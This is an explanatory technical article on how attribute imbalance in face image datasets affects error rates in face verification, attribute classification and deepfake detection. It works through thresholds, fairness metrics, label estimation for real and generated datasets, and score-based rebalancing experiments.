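# Attribute imbalance in face image datasets and its effect on model fairness

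## What attribute imbalance is and how it changes a model's errors

Developers use face image datasets to train and test software that recognises people, describes how they look or detects manipulated pictures. Attributes are describable properties of the people in the photographs, such as a smile, a beard, an age group or a hair colour. A dataset gathered from the web almost never contains the values of an attribute in equal amounts. According to figures cited in *Face Recognition* (Robinson, Livitz and colleagues, 2020), White people make up about 70% of LFW, a widely used test set, and about 85% of CASIA-WebFace, a widely used training set, while Indian people make up 3% and 2%. Attributes also correlate with one another. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that, of 39 attributes in the celebrity photograph set CelebA, 21 appear more often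 on women and 18 more often on men. On average, 80% of the images that show a given attribute show people of one gender.

Models trained on such data often make more errors on some groups than on others. A group here means the images that share an attribute value or a combination of values, such as blond men. The imbalance sometimes causes the difference in errors, but a group can also get worse results because its photographs are darker or because the test contains harder cases for it. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) trained a recognition network on a dataset balanced across four ethnic groups, and its error rates still differed between them. Isolating the effect of an imbalance requires varying it while holding the rest of the data fixed.

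### Three tasks and where the threshold comes in

Face verification means deciding whether two images show the same person. A genuine pair consists of two images of one person, an impostor pair of images of two different people. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in the networks of Linghu and colleagues), and a similarity score compares two embeddings by the angle between them. Training, however, uses no pairs. Every person in the training set has a centre in the space of embeddings, and the network learns to place each image near the right centre. The widely used ArcFace loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

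$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{c\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_c}}$$

Here θ_y is the angle between the image and the centre of the correct person, and θ_c is the angle between the image and the centre of some other person c. The margin m makes the correct angle count as larger than it is, so the network must bring the image closer to the correct centre than it would need to just to make that centre the nearest. The factor s sets how sharply the loss reacts to changes in these angles.

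The threshold is applied only after training. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) defines the false match rate as the share of impostor pairs that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate as the share of genuine pairs that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. Operators usually choose the false match rate they can tolerate and set the threshold to achieve it. NIST, the US standards institute, does the same in *FRTE Demographics*, its ongoing comparison of commercial and academic systems, where it allows 3 false matches per 100,000 impostor pairs overall.

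Attribute classification takes one image and predicts, say, whether the person is smiling. The network gives a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute, and training minimises cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gave to the right answer. A threshold of 0.5 is the obvious choice, though Wang and colleagues instead picked for each attribute the threshold with the best F-score on held-out images. (The F-score combines precision, the share of positive labels that are correct, with the share of actual positives that the model finds.)

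Deepfake detectors classify a face as either real or manipulated or generated by software. Training again uses cross-entropy. The baseline detector in *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (2025) is trained on one collection of real and forged videos, FaceForensics++, and is also tested on three others. A false positive here is a real face that the detector flags as fake. To compare groups, *FairReL* (2026) uses validation images to set the threshold so that the detector catches 90% of the fakes, then keeps that threshold fixed.

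### Four kinds of imbalance

In share imbalance, the simplest kind, one attribute value makes up a much larger part of the dataset than its alternative. The attribute need not be related to what the model predicts, and *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) includes this in its definition. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures evenness with normalised entropy, which is 1 when all values are equally common and falls towards 0 as one value approaches 100% of the dataset. An 80/20 split has a normalised entropy of 0.72.

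Association means that two attributes, or an attribute and the value to be predicted, occur together more often than they would by chance. A dataset can have equal numbers of men and women, and of smiling and unsmiling faces, and still contain far more smiling women than smiling men. Yang and colleagues measure association with normalised mutual information, which is 1 when attributes determine each other and 0 when they are independent.

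It also matters whether an attribute varies from person to person or within one person's images, a difference that is easy to miss in a table of percentages. If half of the men's images in a training set show a beard, then either half of the men wear a beard in every image, or every man has a beard in half of his images. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, built both versions from the same 5,000 men for their beard experiments. The two versions affect a verification network differently, even though the share of bearded images is the same. Where each man has only one look, whether he has a beard helps the network to tell him from half of the others. Where each man has both, the loss draws his bearded and shaven images towards the same centre, which favours features that do not change when he shaves.

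Gender rarely varies across one person's images, but a dataset can still be imbalanced by gender if it contains fewer women than men or fewer images of each woman than of each man. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) varied these two factors separately in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*.

Finally, the training data and the test data can differ. A smile classifier trained on images in which 60% of the women smile may be used on passport photographs, where nobody does. In the extreme case, an attribute value is missing from the training data and appears only when the model is in use. Whether the other kinds of imbalance do visible harm often depends on this mismatch, because a model that has learned the skew in its training set scores better on a test set with the same skew.

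### Small groups weigh little in an average

Training minimises the average loss over all images. If group g makes up a share α_g of them and has average loss L_g, the total is

$$L = \sum_g \alpha_g L_g$$

If a group makes up 1% of the data and the model errs on 40% of its images, against 2% of everyone else's, the average error is 2.38%. A change to the model that halved the small group's error to 20% but raised everyone else's to 2.3% would raise the average to 2.48%, so training to minimize average error would not favor it. Linghu and colleagues address this by multiplying each image's loss by N/(D·N_d), where N is the number of images, D the number of groups and N_d the size of the image's own group. In the example, each image from the small group then counts about 99 times as much as any other, and the same change lowers the weighted error from 21% to about 11%.

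This account is correct but incomplete, because it assumes that the groups compete. Large networks can often fit every training image. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, the training loss went to zero both with and without extra sampling of rare cases, and where the loss is already zero, weighting it has no effect. In that case, the small group has too few different examples for the network to handle new ones, and repeating the same images does not add variety.

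Controlled tests are consistent with this. Cherepanova and colleagues varied the proportion of men and women in the training data while holding the total number of people and images constant. They tested identification, a task related to verification, in which the system searches a gallery of known people for the closest match. Raising the proportion of men increased accuracy for men and reduced it for women, and the losses were steepest when a gender was almost absent. Once a gender made up about 10% of the people, further additions helped less.

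Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on twelve datasets of images, text and medical records, and found that the benefit of balancing depends on the kind of imbalance. They split each network into the part that extracts features and the final layer that classifies. Balancing the data for the final layer improved accuracy on the worst-off group by 8.1% where association dominated, but did not improve it where share imbalance dominated. For share imbalance, balancing helped only while the network was learning features, and the gain was 1.1%.

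### An associated attribute becomes a cue

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of association in an experiment that used objects instead of faces. They took ten classes of object with 5,000 training images each. They turned 5% of the images grey in five classes and 95% grey in the other five. Half of the whole set was therefore in colour, so there was no share imbalance. A network trained on this set classified 89.0% of colour test images correctly, while a network trained only on grey images reached 93.0%. The first network did worse even though its training set included colour images. Most of its errors were images wrongly assigned to the five mostly colour classes, because it had learned to treat colour as evidence for those classes.

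A small calculation shows how the same thing happens with a smile. Suppose a training set with equal numbers of women and men, in which 60% of the women and 40% of the men smile. A classifier that minimises its loss on these data combines the evidence of the mouth with whatever else predicts a smile. In log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a smile divided by the probability of no smile, the two simply add:

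$$\log\frac{P(\text{smile}\mid \text{mouth, gender})}{P(\text{no smile}\mid \text{mouth, gender})} = \text{evidence from the mouth} + \log\frac{P(\text{smile}\mid\text{gender})}{P(\text{no smile}\mid\text{gender})}$$

The last term is log(0.6/0.4) = +0.405 for a woman and log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405 for a man. If the mouth gives no evidence either way, the middle term is 0 and the scores are 0.6 for the woman and 0.4 for the man. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the woman as smiling and the man as not smiling, even though their mouths are identical. The same happens whenever the middle term is between −0.405 and +0.405.

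To turn this into error rates, assume that the mouth evidence follows a normal distribution with mean +2 for smiling faces and −2 for unsmiling ones, and a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. A classifier that ignored gender would then find 84.1% of the smiles and wrongly see one on 15.9% of unsmiling faces. The classifier that uses gender does this:

| | Smiling faces labelled smiling | Unsmiling faces labelled smiling |
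|---|---|---|
| Women | 88.5% | 21.3% |
| Men | 78.7% | 11.5% |

Overall, the classifier that uses the cue is right 84.6% of the time on data like its training set, half a percentage point better than the classifier without it. Training favours the cue only because of this gain. On a test set where half of the women and half of the men smile, the classifier's accuracy drops to 83.6%, and using the cue now lowers accuracy. The association between gender and smiling is weak by the usual measure, with a normalised mutual information of 0.03.

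Yang and colleagues express the same reasoning by writing the probability of a label as the product of three terms: the evidence from the features that define the label, a factor for the attribute, and the label's overall frequency. For the woman with the neutral mouth, this is 1 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, where 1.2 is the share of women among smiling faces (0.6) divided by their share of the dataset (0.5). If an attribute is independent of the label, its factor is 1 however rare the attribute is. Share imbalance alone therefore gives a model no cue about the label, and it harms a group only because the group has too little weight and too few examples.

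One possible repair is to divide the attribute's factor out of the product. Wang and colleagues had a network predict class and colour jointly, then divided each score by that combination's frequency in the training data. Accuracy, averaged over colour and grey test images, rose from 88.5% to 90.3%. In the smile example, this division returns both neutral mouths to 0.5. The method requires known training frequencies and scores that behave like probabilities.

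### One threshold, different score distributions

A verification model can separate genuine from impostor pairs equally well in two groups and still have different error rates for them at the same threshold. Suppose that impostor scores in group A average 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and genuine scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15. In group B, both averages are 0.05 higher and the standard deviations are the same. If both distributions are normal, a threshold of 0.372 produces one false match per 10,000 impostor pairs in group A and 6.4 in group B. Group B also has fewer false non-matches, 3.2% against 6.4%. The small shift has a large effect on false matches because the threshold is far out in the tail of the impostor scores, where the curve falls steeply.

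Real systems show such shifts. Robinson and colleagues tested a network on eight groups with the same number of people, faces and genuine pairs in each. With a single threshold, false match rates differed by about a factor of two between groups. Separate thresholds brought each group close to the intended rate, but they require the system to know or guess each person's group. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) raises the same objection for deepfake detectors.

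Under-representation in training can shift a group's scores. NIST names it as a possible cause, but it is one of several. Balanced training data can improve the averages of the score distributions, according to Linghu and colleagues, but false matches come from the tails of those distributions.

### The test set can create a gap by itself

Suppose a verification system errs on 2% of pairs in which both images show the same facial hair and on 6% of mixed pairs, with a beard in one image only. It does so for everybody. In one group 10% of the test pairs are mixed, and in another 50% are:

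- 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%
- 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 6% = 4.0%

The second group's error rate is two thirds higher overall, but the two groups have the same error rate within each kind of pair. Retraining on balanced data would therefore be the wrong response.

A test set can have equal numbers of people and images in each group and still have attribute imbalance. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) drew 200 people with 15 images each from each of eight groups, then 100 with 20, then 50 with 25, and the score distributions barely changed. Head pose, brightness and image quality do change them. They therefore built a test set of mostly frontal, evenly lit, good-quality images and removed images filed under the wrong person. With the threshold set to fix the false match rate for White men, the rate for Asian women was 53 times as high on an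 older set balanced by numbers and 16 times as high on the new one. Both sets draw on the same source collection, but several things changed at once, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the drop.

In verification, the pair is the right unit to balance because each score belongs to a pair of images. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) therefore looks at the difference in brightness between the two images of a genuine pair, whereas earlier work rated each image alone. In identification, Cherepanova and colleagues found that imbalance in the gallery often pushes errors in the opposite direction from imbalance in the training data. As a result, a developer who randomly splits one skewed dataset into training and test sets can underestimate the model's bias.

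### How to measure unequal errors

For classifiers and deepfake detectors, the basic quantities are the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model labels positive, and the false positive rate, the share of actual negatives that it labels positive. The gap in each rate is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses the larger of the two gaps as its main measure, which it calls equalized odds. In the smile example, both gaps are 9.8 percentage points. Comparing accuracy by gender would not reveal them, because accuracy on data like the training set is 84.6% for both women and men.

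Two other measures count positive labels whether or not they are correct. The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often groups receive a positive label. Here 61.6% of women and 38.4% of men receive one, a gap of 23 points, while the true difference is 20 points. Bias amplification, which Wang and colleagues report, compares women's share of positive labels (61.6%) with their share of actual positives (60%). *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) adds a variant of the false positive gap that compares each group with the whole population.

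A gap in false positive rates between groups means little without a fixed threshold. For example, a detector that flags nothing has no gap, because it has no false positives in any group. *FairReL* therefore fixes its threshold before measuring the gap.

For verification, the corresponding measure is each group's false match rate at one common threshold. NIST reports the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's, along with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Linghu and colleagues use a version of the coefficient from an international standard, which runs from 0 when all groups have equal rates to 1 when a single group has all the false matches. Groups A and B above would score 0.73. Many papers instead compare accuracies with each group at its own best threshold, which can reverse the conclusion. When Linghu and colleagues moved to a larger network, the spread of such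 accuracies shrank from 0.93 to 0.67 points, while the Gini coefficient at a common threshold rose from 0.64 to 0.88. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) points out that error curves drawn separately for each group have the same weakness, because they hide that groups reach the same false match rate at different thresholds.

The measure d-prime needs no threshold. It is the distance between the average genuine score and the average impostor score, divided by their pooled spread:

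$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{genuine}}-\mu_{\text{impostor}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{genuine}}+\sigma^2_{\text{impostor}}\right)}}$$

A higher d-prime means that the model separates a group's pairs better, but two groups with the same d-prime can still have different error rates at a given threshold. Groups A and B both have a d-prime of 4.7, although one has 6.4 times the false matches of the other. For detectors, the corresponding measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random fake image scores higher than a random real one.

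Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is the standard measure in research on associations because a model can have high average accuracy and still fail on a rare combination of attributes. However, it can miss poor precision. On several datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, meaning they found more of the actual positives but also raised more false alarms. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when the worst group is small. With 100 test images and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone moves the result by about eight points in either direction.

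## Estimating attributes in four face recognition training sets

Measuring an imbalance requires attribute labels, which large face recognition training sets rarely have. BUPT-BalancedFace and BUPT-GlobalFace, two sets of photographs built for research on ethnic bias, record only each person's identity and which of four ethnic groups they belong to. In *Massively Annotated Datasets for Assessment of Synthetic and Real Data*, Neto, Mamede and colleagues (2024) used a classifier to estimate 45 further attributes for every image in both sets and in two sets of computer-generated faces, Syn-GAN and CPD-25. They wanted to find out why networks trained on generated faces recognise real people less well.

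| Dataset | Images | People | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUPT-BalancedFace | 1.3 million | 28,000 | photographs, 7,000 people from each ethnic group |
| BUPT-GlobalFace | 2 million | 38,000 | photographs, ethnic groups in the proportions of the world population |
| Syn-GAN | 500,000 | a different face in every image | generative adversarial network |
| CPD-25 | 500,000 | 10,000 | diffusion model |

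A generative adversarial network learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step. IDiff-Face, the diffusion model behind CPD-25, takes an identity as input and produces 50 images of it. Its developers controlled only the identity, and left beards, smiles and ages to the model.

### From a face to a label

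Labelling starts with FaceNet, a recognition network that turns an aligned photograph into an embedding of 128 numbers, called a template in this literature. A much smaller network, the Massive Attribute Classifier (MAC), then predicts all the attributes from those 128 numbers alone.

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) built the MAC in *Beyond Identity* for a different purpose, to find out how much can be learned about a person from a stored template. All the attributes share one layer of 512 units. Each attribute then has its own branch, with another 512 units and an output layer that gives a probability for each possible value.

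Working from templates takes little computation, but the MAC can only detect attributes that FaceNet's templates preserve. FaceNet is trained to produce similar templates for all images of one person, whether or not the person is smiling. On CelebA, the MAC's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on images with the attribute and on images without it) was 98.9% for "male" and 92.1% for "no beard", but only 80.1% for "smiling" and 74.5% for "mouth slightly open". When Terhörst and colleagues kept only the half of the images on which the MAC was most confident, its balanced accuracy for "smiling" rose to 92.9%.

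The measure of confidence comes from dropout. During training, dropout switches off each unit at random, here with a probability of one half, so that the network cannot rely too much on any single unit. Developers normally turn it off once training is over. The MAC leaves it on and processes each template 100 times, each time with a different random part of the network missing. The 100 passes vote on the value of the attribute, and the reliability of the result is

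$$\text{rel} = \frac{1-\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|x_i-x_j|$$

Here m is the number of passes, and x_i is the probability of the winning value in pass i. The sum on the left is the average of these probabilities. The double sum on the right is the average difference between two passes, and the formula subtracts it, so disagreement lowers the score. The constant α balances the two terms, and both studies use 0.5.

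Suppose that the MAC labels a face as bearded, with 90 passes giving "beard" a probability of 0.95 and 10 passes giving it 0.85. The average is 0.94. Of the 10,000 pairs of passes in the double sum, 1,800 combine a 0.95 with a 0.85, so the average difference is 0.018:

$$0.5 \times 0.94 - 0.5 \times 0.018 = 0.461$$

On another face, 60 passes give "beard" a probability of 0.9 and 40 give it 0.2. "Beard" still wins the vote, but the average is 0.62, and 4,800 pairs are 0.7 apart, which makes an average difference of 0.336:

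$$0.5 \times 0.62 - 0.5 \times 0.336 = 0.142$$

The highest possible score is 0.5. If all 100 passes had given 0.62, the score would have been 0.31, so the split between the passes reduces this face's reliability by more than half.

Each attribute has its own threshold. If the threshold is met, the vote determines whether the label is positive or negative. Otherwise, the label is undefined.

The original method draws 100 new random versions of the network for every image, which is slow for millions of images. Neto and colleagues used the same 100 versions for each batch of 1,024 images. This made the labelling hundreds of times faster, and the batch size had no statistically significant effect on the labels.

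### How MAAD-Face moved labels between datasets

The thresholds come from Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *MAAD-Face*, who wanted to copy the labels of two smaller datasets onto a large one. The sources were CelebA, with 40 attributes on about 200,000 images, and LFW, with more than 70 attributes on 13,000 images. The target was VGGFace2, a collection of 3.3 million photographs of about 9,100 people that had almost no attribute labels. The transfer went as follows:

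1. They trained one MAC on each source, using 80% of the people, and tested it on the other 20%, for whom the source's own labels served as the answers.
2. For every attribute they looked for a reliability threshold above which balanced accuracy exceeded 90%, while at least half of the VGGFace2 images still cleared it. They dropped attributes for which no such threshold existed.
3. They ran both classifiers on VGGFace2. If both sources had an attribute, they kept the label with the higher expected accuracy at its level of reliability.
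4. If an image came out with two values that exclude each other, such as blond hair and black hair, they set those labels to undefined.

The result has 47 attributes, and 20.3% of all values are undefined. The published total of 123.9 million labels excludes undefined values. Neto and colleagues, who withheld "chubby" and "attractive" for ethical reasons, report a total of roughly 189 million. That is about 45 attributes for every image, so their total must include undefined values and is not comparable with the 123.9 million.

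Some of these labels have a long ancestry. The attribute values in LFW are scores from an older classifier, and Terhörst and colleagues discarded 51.7% of them as too unreliable before training on the rest. "Square face" comes mainly from LFW. A square-face label on a generated image in CPD-25 is therefore the output of a classifier that learned from the output of another classifier. (Three people who checked MAAD-Face agreed with 80% of its square-face labels, against 99% for "male".)

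The 90% target also applies to photographs. Terhörst and colleagues measured how accuracy rises with reliability on held-out images from CelebA and LFW, and this relation may not hold for generated faces.

### Which attributes differed between photographs and generated faces

Neto and colleagues compared each photographic set with each generated set and listed the seven most and seven least similar attributes for each of the four pairs. "Male", "no beard", "smiling" and "square face" were repeatedly among the least similar. The photographic sets contain more men than women, while the reverse is true of the generated sets. Beards are much rarer in the generated sets, but this is probably not a separate finding, since a set with fewer men will have fewer beards. "White" also differed strongly in the comparisons with BalancedFace, because most of the generated faces are white. Heavy makeup is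 extremely rare in the generated sets, even though they contain more women.

It is unclear whether the generators created these imbalances or reproduced them from their training data. According to *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024), the model behind CPD-25 was trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. If FFHQ has few bearded men, a model that matched its distribution exactly would also generate few. Testing this would require labelling FFHQ with the same classifier, but FFHQ was not among the four sets.

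"Young", "middle-aged" and "senior" were among the most similar attributes. At least for "middle-aged", this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that is close to guessing will produce similar shares for almost any two datasets. When Terhörst and colleagues tested the MAC on ColorFeret, a set of photographs taken under controlled conditions, its balanced accuracy with frontal lighting was 85% for "senior" and 78% for "young", but 53% for "middle-aged", close to the 50% expected from guessing.

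A match across whole datasets also leaves open how age varies within one person's images, which Neto and colleagues did not measure.

Smiling poses a different problem, because most of the smile labels on generated faces are undefined. Take two invented sets of 100 images each:

| | Smiling | Not smiling | Undefined | Smiling, of all images | Smiling, of defined labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
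| Photographs | 45 | 35 | 20 | 45% | 56% |
| Generated faces | 25 | 15 | 60 | 25% | 63% |

The generated set has the lower share of smiling faces when all images are counted, but the higher share when only images with defined labels are counted. Even if every defined label is correct, the true share in the generated set could be anywhere from 25% to 85%. The undefined images can't be ignored, because they aren't a random sample of the set. They are the faces on which the 100 passes disagreed or gave middling probabilities, and faint smiles are likely to be over-represented among them. The measured difference in smiling therefore shows that the classifier responds differently to generated faces, but not which set has more smiles.

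Averaged over all attributes, the share of undefined labels was about the same on generated faces as on photographs. Facial hair had fewer undefined labels on generated faces, which fits the larger number of women among them, since it is easy to establish that a woman has no beard. Smiling, lipstick and earrings had more. Neto and colleagues suggest that a generator may smooth over features unrelated to identity. However, the MAC was already weak on smiles in real photographs, so the labels alone are not enough to determine how much of the problem comes from the generated images.

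### Comparing whole datasets with Kullback–Leibler divergence

Comparing one attribute at a time misses associations between attributes. Neto and colleagues therefore estimated how probable each combination of attributes is in each dataset, using kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every data point and adds the bumps up. They then compared the datasets by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

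$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

P is the distribution being approximated and Q is the approximation. The result is 0 if the two are identical and grows when combinations that are common in P are rare in Q.

A single attribute with two values is enough to show how it behaves. Let 40% of the people in a photographic set have a beard, and 1% of those in a generated set. With natural logarithms, using the generated set to approximate the photographs gives

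$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.01}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.99}=1.18$$

and using the photographs to approximate the generated set gives

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.4}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.6}=0.46$$

Both calculations use the same shares. The divergence is larger when the generated set serves as Q because beards are common in the photographs but have almost no probability under Q. If the generated set had no beards at all, the divergence would be infinite in that direction and only 0.51 in the other. A large difference between the two directions is therefore a sign that one dataset covers a narrower range than the other.

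Each pair of datasets has two divergences, one for each direction:

| First dataset | Second dataset | Second approximates first | First approximates second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFace | CPD-25 | 2.223 | 0.507 |
| GlobalFace | Syn-GAN | 3.007 | 1.010 |
| BalancedFace | CPD-25 | 1.223 | 0.247 |
| BalancedFace | Syn-GAN | 1.984 | 0.613 |
| GlobalFace | BalancedFace | 0.708 | 0.409 |
| CPD-25 | Syn-GAN | 0.371 | 0.249 |

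The divergence is 2.223 when CPD-25 approximates GlobalFace and 0.507 when GlobalFace approximates CPD-25. If the logarithm is natural, the attribute combinations of people in GlobalFace are on (geometric) average 9.2 times less probable under CPD-25 than under GlobalFace, and those of people in CPD-25 are 1.7 times less probable under GlobalFace than under CPD-25.

The divergences between the two photographic sets, BalancedFace and GlobalFace, are 0.708 and 0.409, which provide a baseline. CPD-25 approximates GlobalFace much less well than BalancedFace does, but BalancedFace approximates CPD-25 better (0.247) than either photographic set approximates the other. The photographs therefore include most of what CPD-25 contains, but much of their content is rare in CPD-25. Neto and colleagues interpret this as a lack of diversity in the generated sets.

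They also sorted the people in BalancedFace, GlobalFace and CPD-25 into three clusters by their attributes. The two photographic sets were spread similarly over the clusters, but more than 60% of CPD-25 fell into one cluster and less than 10% into another. This is weaker support than it seems, because the clustering uses the same estimated labels as the divergences. If the MAC labels generated faces wrongly, as it seems to do with smiles, both analyses contain the error. The size of a divergence also depends on the width of the bumps in the density estimate, so the ordering of the results is more informative than any one figure.

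Before estimating the densities, Neto and colleagues represented each person by the most common combination of attribute values in that person's images. Someone who smiles in 20 of 50 images would usually be counted as not smiling. The divergences therefore measure differences between people and capture almost none of the variation within one person's images, which has a separate effect on a verification network.

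### What followed from the measurement

Neto and colleagues measured imbalance but not its effect, since they trained no recognition network. They write that they had not found a clear answer to why networks trained on generated faces do worse. A network trained on CPD-25 might do worse because of the missing beards, something else about the images, or both.

*Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) later measured how much nine attributes, among them age, expression, beard area and head angle, vary within each identity in five generated datasets and in the photographs of CASIA-WebFace. This variation was about as large in the generated sets as in the photographs. One of the five sets came from IDiff-Face, the model that produced CPD-25, and it was one of the two sets with the widest spread of ages. More variation did not guarantee better recognition, since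 CASIA-WebFace had the second smallest variation in head angle and still gave the best accuracy on a test that pairs frontal with profile views.

The larger problem they found was that images supposed to show the same person often looked like different people, sometimes of a different gender or ethnicity. This weakens their finding on variation. Ages and beards will vary more in a folder that contains several people, and counting attributes does not show whether the variation comes from several people or from one person growing older or growing a beard.

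### Graded ethnicity scores in place of yes-or-no labels

Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, argue that having 7,000 people in each of its four ethnic groups does not make BalancedFace ethnically balanced. They argue that people with the same label differ in how clearly they show the traits it stands for, and that a network learns more about a group from some of its members than from others. Unlike the study of the four datasets, this one changes the training data and measures the effect.

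To obtain graded scores, they froze a trained recognition network, added one layer with four outputs (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian), and trained that layer on BalancedFace's existing labels. Each image receives four probabilities, for example 0.7 for Indian, 0.2 for Caucasian and 0.05 for each of the others. Its score is the probability for the group the dataset assigns to the person. The paper warns that a high score means the classifier can easily place the image in that group within this dataset, not that the face is representative of an ethnicity.

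The first experiment tested whether the scores matter. Neto, Damer and colleagues removed half of the people in one group, trained a network on the rest, and measured its accuracy on the same group in Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), a test set with 6,000 verification pairs for each group. With the full training set, accuracy on the African pairs was 93.38%. Keeping the 3,500 Africans with the highest scores gave 92.78%, a random half gave 91.92%, and the 3,500 with the lowest scores gave 89.95%. For the Indian group, the highest-scoring half beat the lowest-scoring half by 0.9 points. For the Asian and Caucasian groups, the choice of half made almost no difference. Wrong labels may explain part of the African result, because people assigned to the wrong group get low scores and are therefore more common in the lowest-scoring half.

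Three sampling methods then use the scores to thin out the whole dataset, removing one person at a time:

| Method | Score of a person | Score of a group | Who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | mean over images | mean over people | lowest scorer in the group with the lowest score |
| Protocol B | sum over images | mean over people | lowest scorer in the group with the lowest score |
| Protocol C | sum over images | sum over people | lowest scorer in the group with the highest score |

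If one person has 10 images that average 0.9 and another has 100 images that average 0.6, Protocol A would remove the second person, whose mean is lower. Protocols B and C would remove the first, whose image scores total 9, compared with 60 for the second. Protocol C removes people from the highest-scoring group because its group score is a total, which falls with every removal. Under A and B, the group score is a mean, which rises when the group loses its lowest scorer.

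None of the methods is designed to keep the number of people in each group equal. Under Protocol A, the Asian group started with the highest mean score, and the first 3,500 people removed all came from the other three groups. The resulting dataset has more even scores but less even group sizes.

The baseline is random removal, which keeps the headcounts roughly equal. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the four RFW groups in percent, followed by the standard deviation of the four accuracies in percentage points. The full dataset of 28,000 people gives an average accuracy of 94.79% and a standard deviation of 1.39 percentage points.

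| People kept | Random | Protocol A | Protocol B | Protocol C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | 94.86 / 1.27 | 94.87 / 1.17 | 95.02 / 1.24 | 94.85 / 1.27 |
| 24,500 | 94.36 / 1.39 | 94.65 / 1.13 | 94.80 / 0.97 | 94.62 / 1.33 |
| 21,000 | 93.85 / 1.44 | 94.01 / 1.11 | 94.73 / 1.11 | 94.17 / 1.60 |
| 14,000 | 91.75 / 1.62 | 91.75 / 0.55 | 92.96 / 1.60 | 92.73 / 1.57 |

Protocol B with 24,500 people gives the most attractive result. Average accuracy is the same as with the full dataset, and the spread falls from 1.39 to 0.97. Accuracy rises from 93.38% to 93.98% on African faces and falls from 96.67% to 96.18% on Caucasian faces.

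Protocol A has the smallest spread in the table, 0.55 with 14,000 people, mainly because it lowers accuracy for the best-served group. Caucasian accuracy drops from 96.67% on the full dataset to 92.01%, and African accuracy from 93.38% to 90.95%. Compared with random removal at the same size, African and Asian accuracy are about one point higher, Caucasian accuracy is 1.8 points lower, and the average is identical. All four groups do worse under Protocol A than on the full dataset, so an operator who could use the full dataset would have no reason to prefer Protocol A.

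Part of the advantage of Protocols B and C may come from larger training sets rather than from ethnicity. Both protocols favour people with many images, and the comparison fixes the number of people but not the number of images, so their training sets will tend to be larger than the random ones. The extra images alone could raise accuracy. Protocol A ignores the number of images, so it tests the scores more cleanly. Its spread was still smaller when Neto, Damer and colleagues first moved every person into the group with the highest score (1.06 with 24,500 people and 0.80 with 14,000), which suggests that the benefit does not come only from discarding wrongly labelled people. However, Protocol A changes both the typical score in each group and the size of the groups, and the experiment cannot show which change narrowed the gap.

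The paper states that balancing by continuous scores consistently outperforms balancing by counts, but its results are more mixed. At 21,000 people, Protocol C has a larger spread than random removal. The small differences at 27,000 people mean little, because chance alone moves a single accuracy by about 0.3 points with 6,000 pairs per group, and the paper reports only one training run per configuration. The paper also computes accuracy separately for each group, which doesn't show whether false match rates at one common threshold moved closer together.

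With a larger network, ResNet-50, and 24,500 people, the spread was 1.13 after random removal, 1.05 under Protocol A, 1.26 under B and 1.22 under C. By this measure, B and C made the network less fair than random removal, yet all four groups had higher accuracy under both. The spread grew under B mainly because the Caucasian group, which was already ahead, gained the most. Neto, Colakovic and colleagues (2024), in *How Knowledge Distillation Mitigates the Synthetic Gap in Fair Face Recognition*, had earlier used the same kind of score to merge two generated training sets. Average accuracy stayed at 84.6% and the spread fell from 4.11 to 3.61, partly because Caucasian accuracy fell by half a point.

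## How wrong attribute labels distort the measured imbalance

The classifier that labelled the four training sets learned many of its attributes from CelebA, so mistakes in CelebA's labels can carry over to any dataset it labels. Each of CelebA's 202,599 images is labelled true or false for 40 attributes, but the dataset's creators wrote only that a professional labelling company assigned the labels. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, point out that the creators documented little about who the annotators were and how they settled ambiguous cases.

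### How consistent the labels are

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labeled the same 1,000 random CelebA images. They disagreed on 3 images for eyeglasses, 34 for "no beard", 141 for smiling and 169 for "young". For high cheekbones they disagreed on 512, about as many as if they had labeled the images at random. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement.

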